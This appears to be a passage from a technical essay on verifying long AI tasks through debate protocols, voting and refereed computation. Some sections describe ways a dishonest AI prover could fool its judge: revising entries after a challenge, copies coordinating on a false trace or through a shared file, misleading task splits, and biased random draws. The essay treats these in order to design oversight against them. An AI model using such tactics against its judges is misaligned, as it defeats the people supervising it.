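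In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) studied how to avoid such errors. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg available. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In tests earlier in 2025, leading models that wrote out the whole solution failed with more than five or six disks.

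Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, calls a small language model separately for each move. Each call contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which MAKER passes to the next call. To correct errors, MAKER samples answers for each move until one is *k* votes ahead of every other.

Let *p* be the probability that a sample is correct. In the worst case, all wrong samples agree with one another. If samples are independent, the correct move then wins the vote with probability

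1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without voting. With a lead of three votes, the probability of a perfect solution is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the length of the task adds few votes per move.

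MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, which erred less often than this, so a lead of three was enough. It also discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. MAKER made every move correctly.

This is strong evidence that models can produce very long records accurately when the steps are simple and similar. It provides little evidence about how to choose the steps, since Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the step size. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle and check each move. MAKER counted answers as votes for the same option only if they matched exactly. That would work for a yes-or-no question about a contract clause, but two explanations of why the clause is ambiguous would rarely match.

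### Mistakes that voting cannot remove

Voting helps only if the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose that at one difficult step the model chooses the same wrong move 60% of the time and the correct move 40% of the time. If voting continues until one move leads by three votes, the correct move wins only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten takes more votes and lowers that to less than 2%.

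*LEAD* (2026) found steps of this kind in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of counters swap places by sliding and jumping. A few steps were much harder than the rest, and on these the model kept choosing the same wrong moves however many times it voted. A method that combined evidence across several steps did better. This seriously qualifies the MAKER result, because a legal or scientific argument is likely to have a few hard steps among many easy ones. Even in the Towers of Hanoi, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

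Repeated samples from one model can share a mistake, and so can a prover and a challenger built from the same model. If the prover and challenger get a step wrong in the same way, the challenger doesn't dispute it, so the step never reaches the judge.

An error in one step can also cause errors in later steps. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on splitting up value-added tax decisions, notes that misclassifying a sale can distort the later reasoning about jurisdiction, tax rate and exemptions. Multiplying the accuracies of the steps can therefore overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of the whole task. The estimate can be too low when errors cluster in the same hard cases, because more of the other cases are then entirely correct.

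*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, similarly treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It describes long runs as tending either to go well or to go badly wrong. Debate works well when one wrong classification leads to 50 wrong entries, because the challenger only needs to point out the classification.

A bad plan is harder to catch. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that split a goal into parts that seem sensible on their own but harm the overall result, for example by leaving out a necessary action or using up the budget too early. Someone who judges only one part may miss the problem. The judge's procedure would need separate entries on whether the parts are complete, in the right order and within budget as a whole. These entries would draw on many earlier ones, so they would be among the hardest for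 a person to judge quickly.

### Letting models choose the pieces

If models could split tasks well, people would not have to write such detailed procedures. Meyerson and colleagues tried an early version of this, in which models proposed ways to split a multiplication of large numbers, and other model calls voted on the proposals and on how to combine the partial answers. They report promising results, but multiplication is an easy test because its rules are known.

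*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies a more flexible method to very long texts. The text is stored in a programming environment outside the main model's input. The model writes code to search and split the text, calls language models on the pieces, and combines their outputs. The method resembles amplification, except that a model does the splitting instead of a person.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) summarises the original results and reproduces the core experiments with two other models. In the original results, ordinary and recursive models both scored close to 100% at retrieving a fact from a long text, but the recursive models did much better on OOLONG, a more complex test. The reproduction found that models could make redundant calls, lose the required format and use huge amounts of text, so splitting a task further does not always help.

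The pieces in these experiments are also far too big for a human judge. *Recursive Language Models* tells its main model that one call can handle around 500,000 characters, about as much as a novel, and warns one model to group its requests to avoid making 1,000 separate calls. Large pieces make sense for saving computation, but a trace needs pieces that a person can check in minutes.

*Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* reports that when models answered through subquestions, their written reasoning matched the basis for their answers more closely. This may be another benefit of smaller questions for people who supervise a model's own reasoning, but it matters less for a trace.

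None of these models had an incentive to split a task misleadingly. A prover rewarded for winning would have that incentive, and could choose pieces that each look acceptable to a judge who sees them alone.

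## Finding the disputed step

A challenger that has carried out the judge's procedure can identify the step where the prover's record goes wrong. It must then direct the judge to that step without making the judge read much or giving the prover a chance to change its account. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave two protocols for this in 2023. In the halving protocol, the models narrow the dispute from the whole procedure to a single step. The pointing protocol was used on the furniture bill. Both protocols assume that a human-judgement query has one fixed answer, whoever replies. Queries with variable answers need a more elaborate version.

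### Halving until one step remains

The halving protocol works with configurations, which are snapshots of the procedure at a given moment. Each snapshot contains the results that later steps may still need and the current place in the instructions, so anyone who had it could carry on from there. In the furniture bill, the snapshot after line 5 contains the $1,400 for the goods and the rest of the bill, but not the cost of the chairs, which no later line uses.

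For a procedure of *T* steps, the debate runs as follows:

1. The prover claims that the procedure, started on question *x*, ends after *T* steps in a configuration with the answer "yes".
2. The prover states the configuration at the midpoint.
3. The challenger says which half is wrong, the one before the midpoint or the one after it.
4. That half becomes the new claim, and the models go back to step 2.
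5. When the claim covers a single step, the judge carries out that step. The prover wins if the result matches and every configuration it stated was well formed.

(The listing in the paper has the halves the wrong way round at step 4, so that the debate would continue in the half the challenger accepts. The proof only works with the disputed half.)

Suppose the procedure has 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576, and the prover's account is correct up to step 699,999 and wrong from step 700,000 onwards. The debate begins like this:

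| Round | Disputed stretch | Midpoint | Prover's snapshot there | Challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | Correct | Second half |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | Wrong | First half |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | Correct | Second half |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | Wrong | First half |

After 20 rounds, the disputed stretch runs from step 699,999 to step 700,000. The judge applies one instruction to the snapshot at step 699,999 and gets a different result from the one the prover stated.

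Completeness is easy to prove. An honest prover runs the procedure once, records each step, and reads the midpoints from that record. All its claims are true, so whichever halves the challenger picks, the debate ends with a true claim about one step, which the judge accepts.

For soundness, suppose the true answer is "no". The opening claim then starts from a correct configuration and ends in an incorrect one. If the prover states a wrong midpoint, the first half has the same fault, and if the midpoint is right, the second half does. An honest challenger has also run the procedure, so it compares the midpoint with its own record and picks the faulty half. After log₂ *T* rounds, the claim covers a single incorrect step, which the judge rejects.

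The argument above holds for any midpoint the prover states. The prover therefore gains nothing by choosing each midpoint after seeing which half the challenger picks, instead of deciding in advance where to put the error.

The main drawback is the size of the snapshots. If a configuration takes up *S* units of space, the judge's time is at most a constant multiple of *S* log *T*, written O(*S* log *T*). In the caffeine review, the snapshot halfway through must include the data from every study that has passed so far, because the pooling step uses all of it. If that takes 30 pages, 20 rounds produce 600 pages. Software could check that the pages are well formed, and a person would then need to read only the last two snapshots, but that is still 60 pages to rule on one step.

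### Pointing to one location

The pointing protocol has only three moves:

1. The prover writes a string *a*, which should equal the true trace *y*.
2. The challenger names a location *t*, along with the entries I(*t*) that step *t* uses.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks whether *a*_t follows from them. If it does, the prover wins, and if not, the challenger wins.

In the million-step example, the challenger supplies only the number 700,000 and a few references. In practice, the prover should record each step's references in the trace, because otherwise a dishonest challenger could point the judge to the wrong entries.

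If the answer is true, an honest prover writes the true trace. Every entry in that trace follows from the entries it uses, so the prover wins whichever entry the challenger disputes.

If the answer is false, the prover's record ends in "yes" but the true trace ends in "no", so the two differ somewhere. The challenger runs the procedure to get the true trace and finds the first entry where they differ. All earlier entries match, so the inputs to that step are correct. The prover's result is therefore wrong given those inputs, and the judge rules for the challenger.

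| | Halving | Pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds before the ruling | About log₂ *T* | 1 |
| Time for each honest model | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*T* log *T*) |
| Time for the judge | O(*S* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) |
| Human-judgement queries | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| What the judge must be able to rely on | Nothing beyond the debate | A trace that the prover cannot alter |

Here, *l* is the length of one human-judgement query. The judge reads at most about *l* entries, and each entry's address takes log₂ *T* bits. For the million-step trace, with snapshots of 100,000 bits and questions of 1,000 bits, *S* log *T* is 2 million and *l* log *T* is 20,000. The models' time also has a factor of log *T*, because they have to keep track of their position. Otherwise, each honest model does little more than run the procedure once.

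Both protocols compare well with methods that use only one prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum as the best such method for computations with limited memory. Its verifier's time grows with *S*² instead of *S*, and nobody knows whether this can be reduced to *S*. It is also far more complicated and, like other single-prover methods, can't handle human-judgement queries.

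### Why the prover must not see the challenge first

The pointing protocol fails if the prover can revise its entries after it learns which one is in dispute. In the furniture bill, the challenger disputes line 7, where the prover subtracted 140 from the 1,400 on line 5 and wrote 1,160. Suppose nobody has kept the trace, so the judge asks the prover what line 5 was, and the prover answers 1,300. Line 7 now looks correct, because 1,300 − 140 is 1,160.

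The challenger could dispute line 5 instead. Line 5 adds 270 for the lamps to line 4, so the prover says that line 4 was 1,030. Each reply is consistent with the disputed line and leaves the error in another line.

One remedy is to store the full trace before the challenger responds. Another is to cross-examine separate copies of the prover. A copy given only the question "What is the result of line 5?" has no information about whether anyone has challenged line 7, so it can't select the false answer that would help. Developers can run several copies of a model or, to use fewer resources, remove the earlier messages from its input and ask again.

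The copies could follow a shared plan from training, such as always giving 1,300 for line 5. Their answers would then form a fixed false trace, and the challenger can find a wrong line in it by questioning more copies.

If software stores the whole trace, the pointing protocol with fixed answers doesn't need copies. The formal definition of cross-examination also lets the judge read selected parts of the debate instead of all of it, and this is the feature that matters when the trace is stored. Copies become useful when the trace is too long to write out at once, or when the models produce entries only on request. The halving protocol needs neither copies nor selective reading, because each midpoint becomes a fixed endpoint of a later claim and the judge has seen every midpoint.

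Honest separate copies have to agree with each other, which is difficult in practice because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Two honest copies might summarise clause 14 differently and appear to contradict each other. Restricting entries to short answers in a fixed format would help, as would giving all copies the same random numbers. The copies must also have no way to communicate, such as a shared file where one could note the challenge.

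### How few bits the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked how little of a debate a judge can read and still always get the right answer. They consider a function *f* that takes an input of *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1. Two debaters take turns writing bits, with Alice arguing that the output is 0 and Bob that it is 1. The judge then reads some bits of the input and the debate, choosing each one based on the bits it has already read.

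The debate query complexity of *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still guarantee that the honest debater wins. The debate itself can be any length.

The main upper bounds are for Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Any computation of fixed length can be written as a Boolean circuit.

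One protocol, adapted from a game by Karchmer and Wigderson, starts at the circuit's output and works back toward the input. Suppose the last gate is an AND gate whose inputs come from OR gates. If its output is 0, as Alice says, at least one of its inputs is 0, and Alice points to it. If she is wrong and the OR gate she points to outputs 1, at least one of that gate's inputs is 1, and Bob points to it. They continue until they reach a bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per level to follow the path, plus the input bit at the end, so DQC(*f*) is at most the depth of the circuit plus 1.

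This works well for shallow circuits, but a circuit can be deep without having very many gates. With 1,000 levels and a million gates, the judge would read 1,001 bits. The pointing protocol does much better, because it gives the bound

DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

where the size is the number of gates. Alice writes the value of every gate. Bob names one gate, which takes log₂(size) bits. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice wrote for that gate, and the values of its two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs. He also wins if he points to the output gate and Alice has written 1 there, since she has then conceded. In all other cases, Alice wins.

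To see that this works, first suppose *f*(*x*) = 0. Alice writes the true values. Every gate then follows from its inputs and the output is 0, so Bob has nothing to point to. Now suppose *f*(*x*) = 1. If Alice writes 1 for the output, Bob points to the output. If she writes 0, at least one gate is wrong given its inputs, and Bob points to that gate. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

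### Checking the judge's own work

The same method can shorten almost any other debate. Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, hold a long debate, and the judge would normally read all of it and run a lengthy check. Alice can carry out that check and write down each step. Bob either accepts her work or names one faulty step, and the judge examines only that step. If a circuit with *m* gates can do the original judge's work, the new judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits.

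Repeating the method can't keep reducing how much the judge reads. A judge that reads *ℓ* bits may need a circuit of about 2^*ℓ* gates, and applying the method again would then require reading *ℓ* + 3 bits, three more than before.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used this result to show that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE (polynomial memory, unlimited time) by also giving the computer an advice string of polynomial length. The advice may be very hard to compute, but it must be the same for all inputs of a given length.

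One direction of the proof starts from the 2018 theorem, in which a polynomial-time judge settles any PSPACE problem. A circuit with a polynomial number of gates, say *n*ᶜ, can compute that judge's decision. The new judge therefore reads *c* log₂ *n* + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose a judge reads only *a* log₂ *n* bits. Each bit it reads can send it to one of two places next, so across all possible debates it looks at fewer than *n*ᵃ places. The debaters can skip any round that the judge would never look at, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. If an honest debater's next move depends on a skipped round, it imagines an arbitrary reply from its opponent. The advice string can contain a polynomial-size table of everything the judge might do. The result is an ordinary debate with a fast judge, and such debates can only settle problems in PSPACE/poly.

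The paper concludes that an input of a million bits requires only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is a little low. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates for an input of *n* bits, the bound is 3 log₂ *n* + 3, which comes to 63 bits here, still a tiny fraction of the input.

### Why the judge can't read much less

If *f* depends on all *n* bits of its input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge that reads *ℓ* bits looks at fewer than 2^*ℓ* places across all possible debates. If 2^*ℓ* is less than *n*, there is some input bit that it never looks at. Flipping that bit sometimes changes the correct answer but never changes the verdict, so the judge is sometimes wrong.

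One example is parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. For a million-bit input, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. A chain of just under a million gates can compute parity if each gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The proof of the upper bound works for any two-input gate, so reading 23 bits is enough.

Letting the judge choose at random where to read hardly helps. A judge that may be wrong up to a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits. The proof takes two inputs that differ in a single bit and have different correct answers. Alice argues as she honestly would on one input, and Bob as he honestly would on the other. The same debate could occur on either input, so a judge that doesn't read the differing bit can't tell which input it has.

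The upper bound also implies that proving a judge must read even six bits more than the minimum, for some problem in NP, would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Since DQC(*f*) is at most log₂(size) + 3, a proof that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* + 6 bits would give log₂(size) ≥ log₂ *n* + 3, so any circuit for the problem would need at least 8*n* gates. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5*n*, though most researchers expect that some of these problems need vastly larger circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this connection partly as an opportunity, since the question about debates may be easier to attack.

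### Constant queries and logarithmic reading

The 2023 theorems give a constant number of human-judgement queries, and the 2026 theorem gives a logarithmic number of bits. These results are compatible because queries and bits are different quantities. A query is a question put to a person, and the pointing protocol needs at most one, however long the trace is. But the judge also has to know which step is in dispute, and the address of that step takes 20 bits for a trace of a million steps and 30 bits for a billion. In the 2023 results, the length of this address appears as the log *T* in the judge's time.

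Software can read the address and fetch the relevant entries, so the person doesn't have to deal with it. The 23-bit figure applies to gates with three one-bit values, so it doesn't measure a person's reading time. A 200-word question about a contract clause takes up roughly 10,000 bits in an ordinary text file, and the person has to read all of it.

The 2026 results also formally assume debaters with unlimited computing power. This matters less for the circuit bound, since an honest Alice only has to evaluate the circuit and an honest Bob only has to check her values, both of which a computer can do quickly if the circuit isn't too large. It matters a lot for PSPACE, where honest debaters may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether logarithmic reading is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power, and how queries about human values would change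 the total. They also ask whether debates between real language models would show the same scaling. Judging by their list of open problems, no experiment has tested this.

### Programs as referees

The idea of settling a large dispute by checking one step is older than AI debate. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client with a weak computer who pays several cloud servers to run the same long computation. If their answers differ, the client acts as referee and finds the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave this approach its name.

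The servers' dispute resembles the halving protocol. If two servers began in the same state and ended in different ones, there is a last step at which they agreed. The referee finds it by binary search and then runs that step.

Because configurations can be large, the servers send hashes of their snapshots instead of the snapshots themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 256 bits long, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two files with the same fingerprint. Once a server has sent a hash, it can't later switch to a different snapshot, just as separate copies stop a model from changing its answers in cross-examination. This guarantee is weaker than that of the debate theorems. It holds only against dishonest servers that can't break the hash function, whereas the theorems allow a dishonest model unlimited computing power.

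Canetti and colleagues first described the protocol for an abstract computer, then adapted it to x86, the instruction set of most PCs. They built a prototype for Windows programs, called Quin, and found it practical in tests on commercial cloud servers.

Blockchains now use this method to protect money. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain, and running programs on it is expensive. Arbitrum is a separate network that processes transactions more cheaply and regularly posts a claim about the results to Ethereum. Anyone can challenge a claim within 6.4 days. If nobody does, Ethereum accepts it, just as a prover's answer stands when the challenger accepts the trace.

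Arbitrum uses a dispute system called BoLD, which it says has run on its two main networks since 12 February 2025. Arbitrum's *BoLD* describes a search on three levels. The disputants first find the block of transactions on which they disagree, out of at most 2²⁶. One block can involve up to 2⁴² computing steps, which is too many to fingerprint one by one, so they divide the block into up to 2¹⁹ large steps, find the disputed one, and then search its 2²³ small steps. In the largest case, they need 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings to find one step among about 300 billion billion. Ethereum then runs that step.

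Posting claims on Arbitrum's largest network also requires a bond of 3,600 WETH, a token worth the same as Ethereum's currency. Anyone who defends a false claim loses the bond. Most of the confiscated money goes to a common treasury. If the winner received most of it, people might profit by starting disputes against themselves.

Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, has a very similar system. Its *Fault Dispute Game* specifies a binary tree of claims. Claims near the top are about the state of the whole network after a given block, and claims lower down are about the state of a simulated computer after a given instruction. *The Game's Afoot*, also from Optimism, explains that the players keep dividing the record until they reach a single instruction, which a program on Ethereum then executes.

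### Disputes about training a model

Machine learning is harder to referee this way because a snapshot of a large model can take up many gigabytes, and even one training step can be too much for the referee's computer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for a client who pays two companies to train the same model and gets two different results.

The referee narrows down the dispute in two phases. In the first, it looks for the training step at which the companies diverged. The companies save snapshots at, for example, 100 points during training and send the referee a hash of each. The referee finds the first hash that differs, and the companies rerun only the stretch just before it, saving 100 new snapshots. Three rounds are enough to find the step among a million. Binary search would need 20 rounds, and sending 100 hashes at once takes almost no resources. The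 reruns add about 1% to the compute used for training. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the snapshots take up a few terabytes. With 20 snapshots per round, storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes and the reruns add just over 5% to the compute.

In the second phase, the referee looks inside the disputed training step, which consists of a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. The companies send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ. Often it can rule without doing any arithmetic. If one company has used the wrong operation, the referee can tell from the model's specification. If the companies disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the snapshot or earlier operation it came from. The referee needs to run the operation only when the companies agree on the inputs but disagree on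 the output. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

This assumes that two honest companies get the same result down to the last bit, which they normally don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over a long training run.

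To fix this, Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes every chip perform operations in the same order. This slows training. A model with a billion parameters took 67% longer to train on one chip and 374% longer on an older one with less memory. Since two companies have to do the work, the total computing time was about 3.3 times that of ordinary training on the newer chip and 9.5 times on the older one. A cryptographic proof that the training was done correctly would take far more, at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the training itself. However, the 2025 version of RepOps only worked when each company used a single chip, and developers train large models on thousands.

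Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* reports that the company now uses Verde in Judge, its service for verifiable model evaluations. It also describes a variant that takes less compute, in which one company trains the model and a second reruns a randomly chosen stretch. If the cheat is confined to one stretch out of 100, this random check misses it 99% of the time, so the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter cheating. A challenger that has redone the whole job finds the cheat every time. Without a challenger, a judge who picked one step at random from a million-step trace with one error would almost never find the error.

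*Refereed Learning* (2025) is related theoretical work on choosing between two finished models. Two competing provers help a referee decide which model better matches a target function. The referee doesn't know which prover is honest, but the definition requires it to choose, with high probability, a model nearly as good as the better one. For example, a protocol might guarantee that the chosen model's error is at most twice the better model's error plus one percentage point. If the better model's error is 4%, the chosen model's error is at most 9%.

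### Why a program is an easy judge

These systems are good evidence that searching for a disputed step works at enormous scale, against opponents with a financial reason to cheat. They are much weaker evidence about debates with human judges, because their reliability depends almost entirely on the referee being a program.

An instruction has one correct result, which anyone can find by running it. An honest party to an Arbitrum dispute therefore knows what result Ethereum will get before putting up any money. By contrast, a model defending a judgement about clause 14 can only predict what a person will say.

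Finding the disagreement is also mechanical for a program. The parties compare fingerprints of their records, which match only if the records are identical, so nobody has to understand them. But two careful lawyers checking the same contract would probably not write identical notes, even if they agreed about everything. A challenger comparing such notes has to work out which differences matter, and it may be mistaken.

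Programmers can also cut a computation into pieces as small as they like, which isn't possible with questions for a person. Verde can divide a matrix multiplication that is too large for its referee into smaller ones and continue the search. And a program's snapshot contains everything that can affect the next step, whereas a person's answer also depends on what they know, how tired they are and how they read the question.

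A program acting as referee can still be wrong, and Arbitrum's guarantee excludes critical bugs in the code that runs the final step. All of these systems also need at least one honest participant. If both companies in a Verde dispute are cheating, the referee exposes one of them and accepts the other's false result. Arun and colleagues mention two companies that rent the same data centre and suffer the same fault. Similarly, a prover and a challenger built from one model can both miss the same error.

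The systems also establish less than a debate has to. Verde can establish that a particular model produced a particular output, but Gensyn says this doesn't make the output correct, and that Verde doesn't detect cases where the model made something up. A judge's procedure for evaluating a contract has to establish whether the contract is any good.

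## Settling a step on which human judges disagree

The halving and pointing protocols don't work for questions on which people disagree, such as whether the dropout rate in the caffeine trial is a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed the stochastic protocol for these questions. In it, the prover predicts how people's answers would split.

### Why a yes-or-no ruling fails

Suppose three-quarters of reviewers would call the dropout rate a clear flaw. An honest prover writes "flawed", the challenger disputes this, and the judge asks one person. A quarter of the time, that person sees no flaw and the honest prover loses. A dishonest challenger can improve its odds by searching the trace for the entry on which people disagree most. If people split evenly on an entry, the challenger wins half the time by disputing it.

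The judge could ask many people and go with the majority. This would make rulings more predictable, but it would change what the procedure computes. Suppose the search finds 40 studies with the same dropout problem. If each study went to its own randomly chosen reviewer, about 30 would be rejected and 10 kept. A prover that must give the majority answer would reject all 40, leaving no studies to pool.

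The theory therefore treats O(*z*) as random. Asking *z* is like picking a person at random and recording their answer, and each new query gets an independent reply. M's verdict is then random too. As in MA, it must be "yes" more than 2/3 of the time when the true answer is "yes", and less than 1/3 of the time otherwise.

The prover can now state a probability for each answer, and the judge can test that probability by asking people. But no finite number of replies can show that a stated probability is exactly right, so the judge has to tolerate small errors, and these can add up. Suppose M has 10,000 steps and outputs "yes" only if every step passes. If each step passes with probability 99.98%, all of them pass only 13.5% of the time, so the right verdict is "no". But if the prover states 100% at every step, the verdict is always "yes". Each statement is wrong by 0.02 percentage points,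 or 2/*T*, and the judge would need tens of millions of replies to detect that error reliably with a general-purpose test.

### The protocol line by line

The prover claims that M outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the challenger disputes this. A number *d*, which is 150 times the sensitivity constant K (defined below) rounded up, sets how precise everyone has to be. The models then go through the steps of M in order. At step *t*:

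1. The prover states *p̂*_t, its estimate of the probability that entry *t* is 1 ("yes"), given the earlier entries that this step uses.
2. Each model asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The models add the two numbers modulo 1, which means that they drop the whole part of the sum. Call the result *z*_t.
4. The prover writes 1 if *z*_t is at most *p̂*_t, and 0 otherwise.
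5. The challenger lets the debate continue or stops it here.

If the challenger never stops the debate, the last entry is the verdict. If the challenger stops it at a human-judgement query, the judge collects 192 *d*² ln 100 human answers to that query and calculates the share that are "yes". The challenger wins if this share differs from *p̂*_t by 1/(4*d*) or more. Otherwise the prover wins.

In the caffeine review, the prover might put the probability that a person sees a flaw at 0.75. If the copies supply 0.62 and 0.85, the sum is 1.47 and *z*_t is 0.47. That is below 0.75, so the entry is "flawed" and the study is excluded. If they supply 0.62 and 0.31, *z*_t is 0.93 and the study stays in. Later steps build on whichever entry results. The challenger can dispute the 0.75 but not the result of the draw.

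When a step is an ordinary calculation, its inputs determine the entry, so an honest prover states a probability of 0 or 1 and the random draw makes no difference. The judge settles disputes about these steps as in the pointing protocol.

Drawing the entries at random keeps the trace to a single path. Fifty yes-or-no judgements can combine in about a million billion ways, and later steps may differ for each combination. Each combination has the same probability of being drawn as it would have had of occurring if people had answered.

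If the challenger stops the debate to dispute a probability and that probability passes the test, the prover wins the whole debate, even if the trace was leading to "no". This means a dishonest challenger can't dispute entry after entry in the hope that one fails.

### What the joint draw prevents

If the prover drew the entries by itself, it could cheat without misstating any probability. It could correctly put the chance of a flaw at 0.75 for each of the 40 studies, then mark as sound only the ten that found the largest benefit from caffeine. The proportion would look right, and the challenger would have no false probability to dispute. A challenger that drew the entries by itself could skew the result the opposite way.

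Adding two numbers modulo 1 prevents both. If one number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the sum is uniformly random too. If a dishonest copy always replies 0.9, the honest copy's number shifts by 0.9, wrapping around at 1, and every value is still equally likely.

The numbers are independent because they come from fresh copies of the model, neither of which has seen the other's number. A copy that had already seen 0.62 could force a result of 0.9 by replying 0.28. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* expresses the hope that debate protocols will become for AI training what cryptographic protocols are for secure computer systems, and this step illustrates the resemblance.

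In practice, it would be simpler for both models to use a trusted random-number generator. Language models asked for a random number tend to favour some numbers over others, which an opponent could exploit.

### The sensitivity constant K

K measures how much small errors in the stated probabilities can change the verdict. Let O′ be another oracle that answers the same questions with slightly different probabilities. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every O′ and every input *x*,

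|P[M^O(*x*) = 1] − P[M^O′(*x*) = 1]| < K · max_z |P[O(*z*) = 1] − P[O′(*z*) = 1]|.

The left side is the change in the probability of a "yes" verdict. The maximum on the right is the largest change in the probability of any one answer. If K is 2 and every stated probability is within one percentage point of the truth, the probability of a "yes" verdict is off by less than two points.

Suppose two-thirds of people would answer "yes" to a question, and M asks a large, odd number of people and reports the majority answer. That answer is almost certain to be "yes". To change that, O′ has to lower the share from two-thirds to about a half, a shift of 1/6. Smaller shifts hardly matter. With 1,001 people, a "yes" majority is still practically certain if the share falls from 67% to 57%. The probability of the verdict can't change by more than 1, so K = 6 is enough.

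The same procedure is far more sensitive when opinion is closely divided. If people split evenly and M queries *N* of them, K is at least about 0.8√*N*, which is roughly 800 for a million people.

The 10,000-step chain is even worse. A shift of 0.0002 at each step moved the probability of "yes" from 13.5% to 100%, so K is at least 0.865/0.0002, or about 4,300. It can't be much more than 10,000, because shifting the probability of one answer by some amount changes the verdict's probability by at most that amount, and doing so at all *T* steps changes it by at most *T* times as much. K is therefore of order *T*, which is the worst possible case.

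Taking a majority vote at each step can fix the chain. Suppose M asks 101 people at each of the 10,000 steps, and 90% of people would approve each step. Approval would have to fall to about two-thirds before a majority was likely to reject even one step. K drops to about 4. The trace now contains over a million questions, but the models answer nearly all of them.

The original chain would also be a poor procedure without debate. A different group of raters could easily shift the average answer by more than 0.02 points, so the verdict would depend on which raters were hired.

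### The theorem

Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper covers any class of questions that a K-Lipschitz procedure decides in *T* steps, with human-judgement queries of length *l*. The stochastic protocol then has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Its costs are:

| | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Time for each honest model | O(K² *T* log *T*) |
| Time for the judge | O(K² + *l* log *T*) |
| Human answers | O(K²) |

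If K stays fixed as the trace grows, the number of human answers also stays fixed. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented a simpler version of this result, with a constant number of human queries for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve in time *T*. That version leaves out K and is too strong unless K is bounded.

The proof depends on how large an error can get past an honest challenger. The honest models estimate each probability by sampling their own predictions of human answers many times. The table shows the outcomes, apart from rare sampling errors. The percentages are for K = 1, where *d* is 150.

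| Error in the prover's stated probability | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/(8*d*), or 0.08 points | An honest prover stays in this range and wins any dispute |
| Below 3/(8*d*), or 0.25 points | An honest challenger lets the debate continue |
| From 3/(8*d*) to 3/(4*d*), or 0.25 to 0.5 points | An honest challenger may stop the debate, and wins if it does |
| 3/(4*d*) or more, or at least 0.5 points | An honest challenger stops the debate and wins |

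So every error that survives is smaller than 1/*d*.

### Replacing the oracle one answer at a time

If nobody stops the debate, the models have drawn each entry from the prover's stated probabilities. This is equivalent to running M with a different oracle, O′, that answers with those probabilities. Each stated probability is within 1/*d* of the true one, so the probability of a "yes" verdict is within K/*d* of its correct value. Because *d* is at least 150K, this error is at most 1/150.

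The proof works backwards from the last entry, which is the verdict. At step *t*, the models draw a 1 with probability *p̂*_t, so the chance of a final "yes" is *p̂*_t times the chance after a 1, plus (1 − *p̂*_t) times the chance after a 0. M would have exactly this chance if O answered 1 to the question at step *t* with probability *p̂*_t. The proof changes that one answer in O and moves back to step *t* − 1. Once it has done this for every step, O has become O′.

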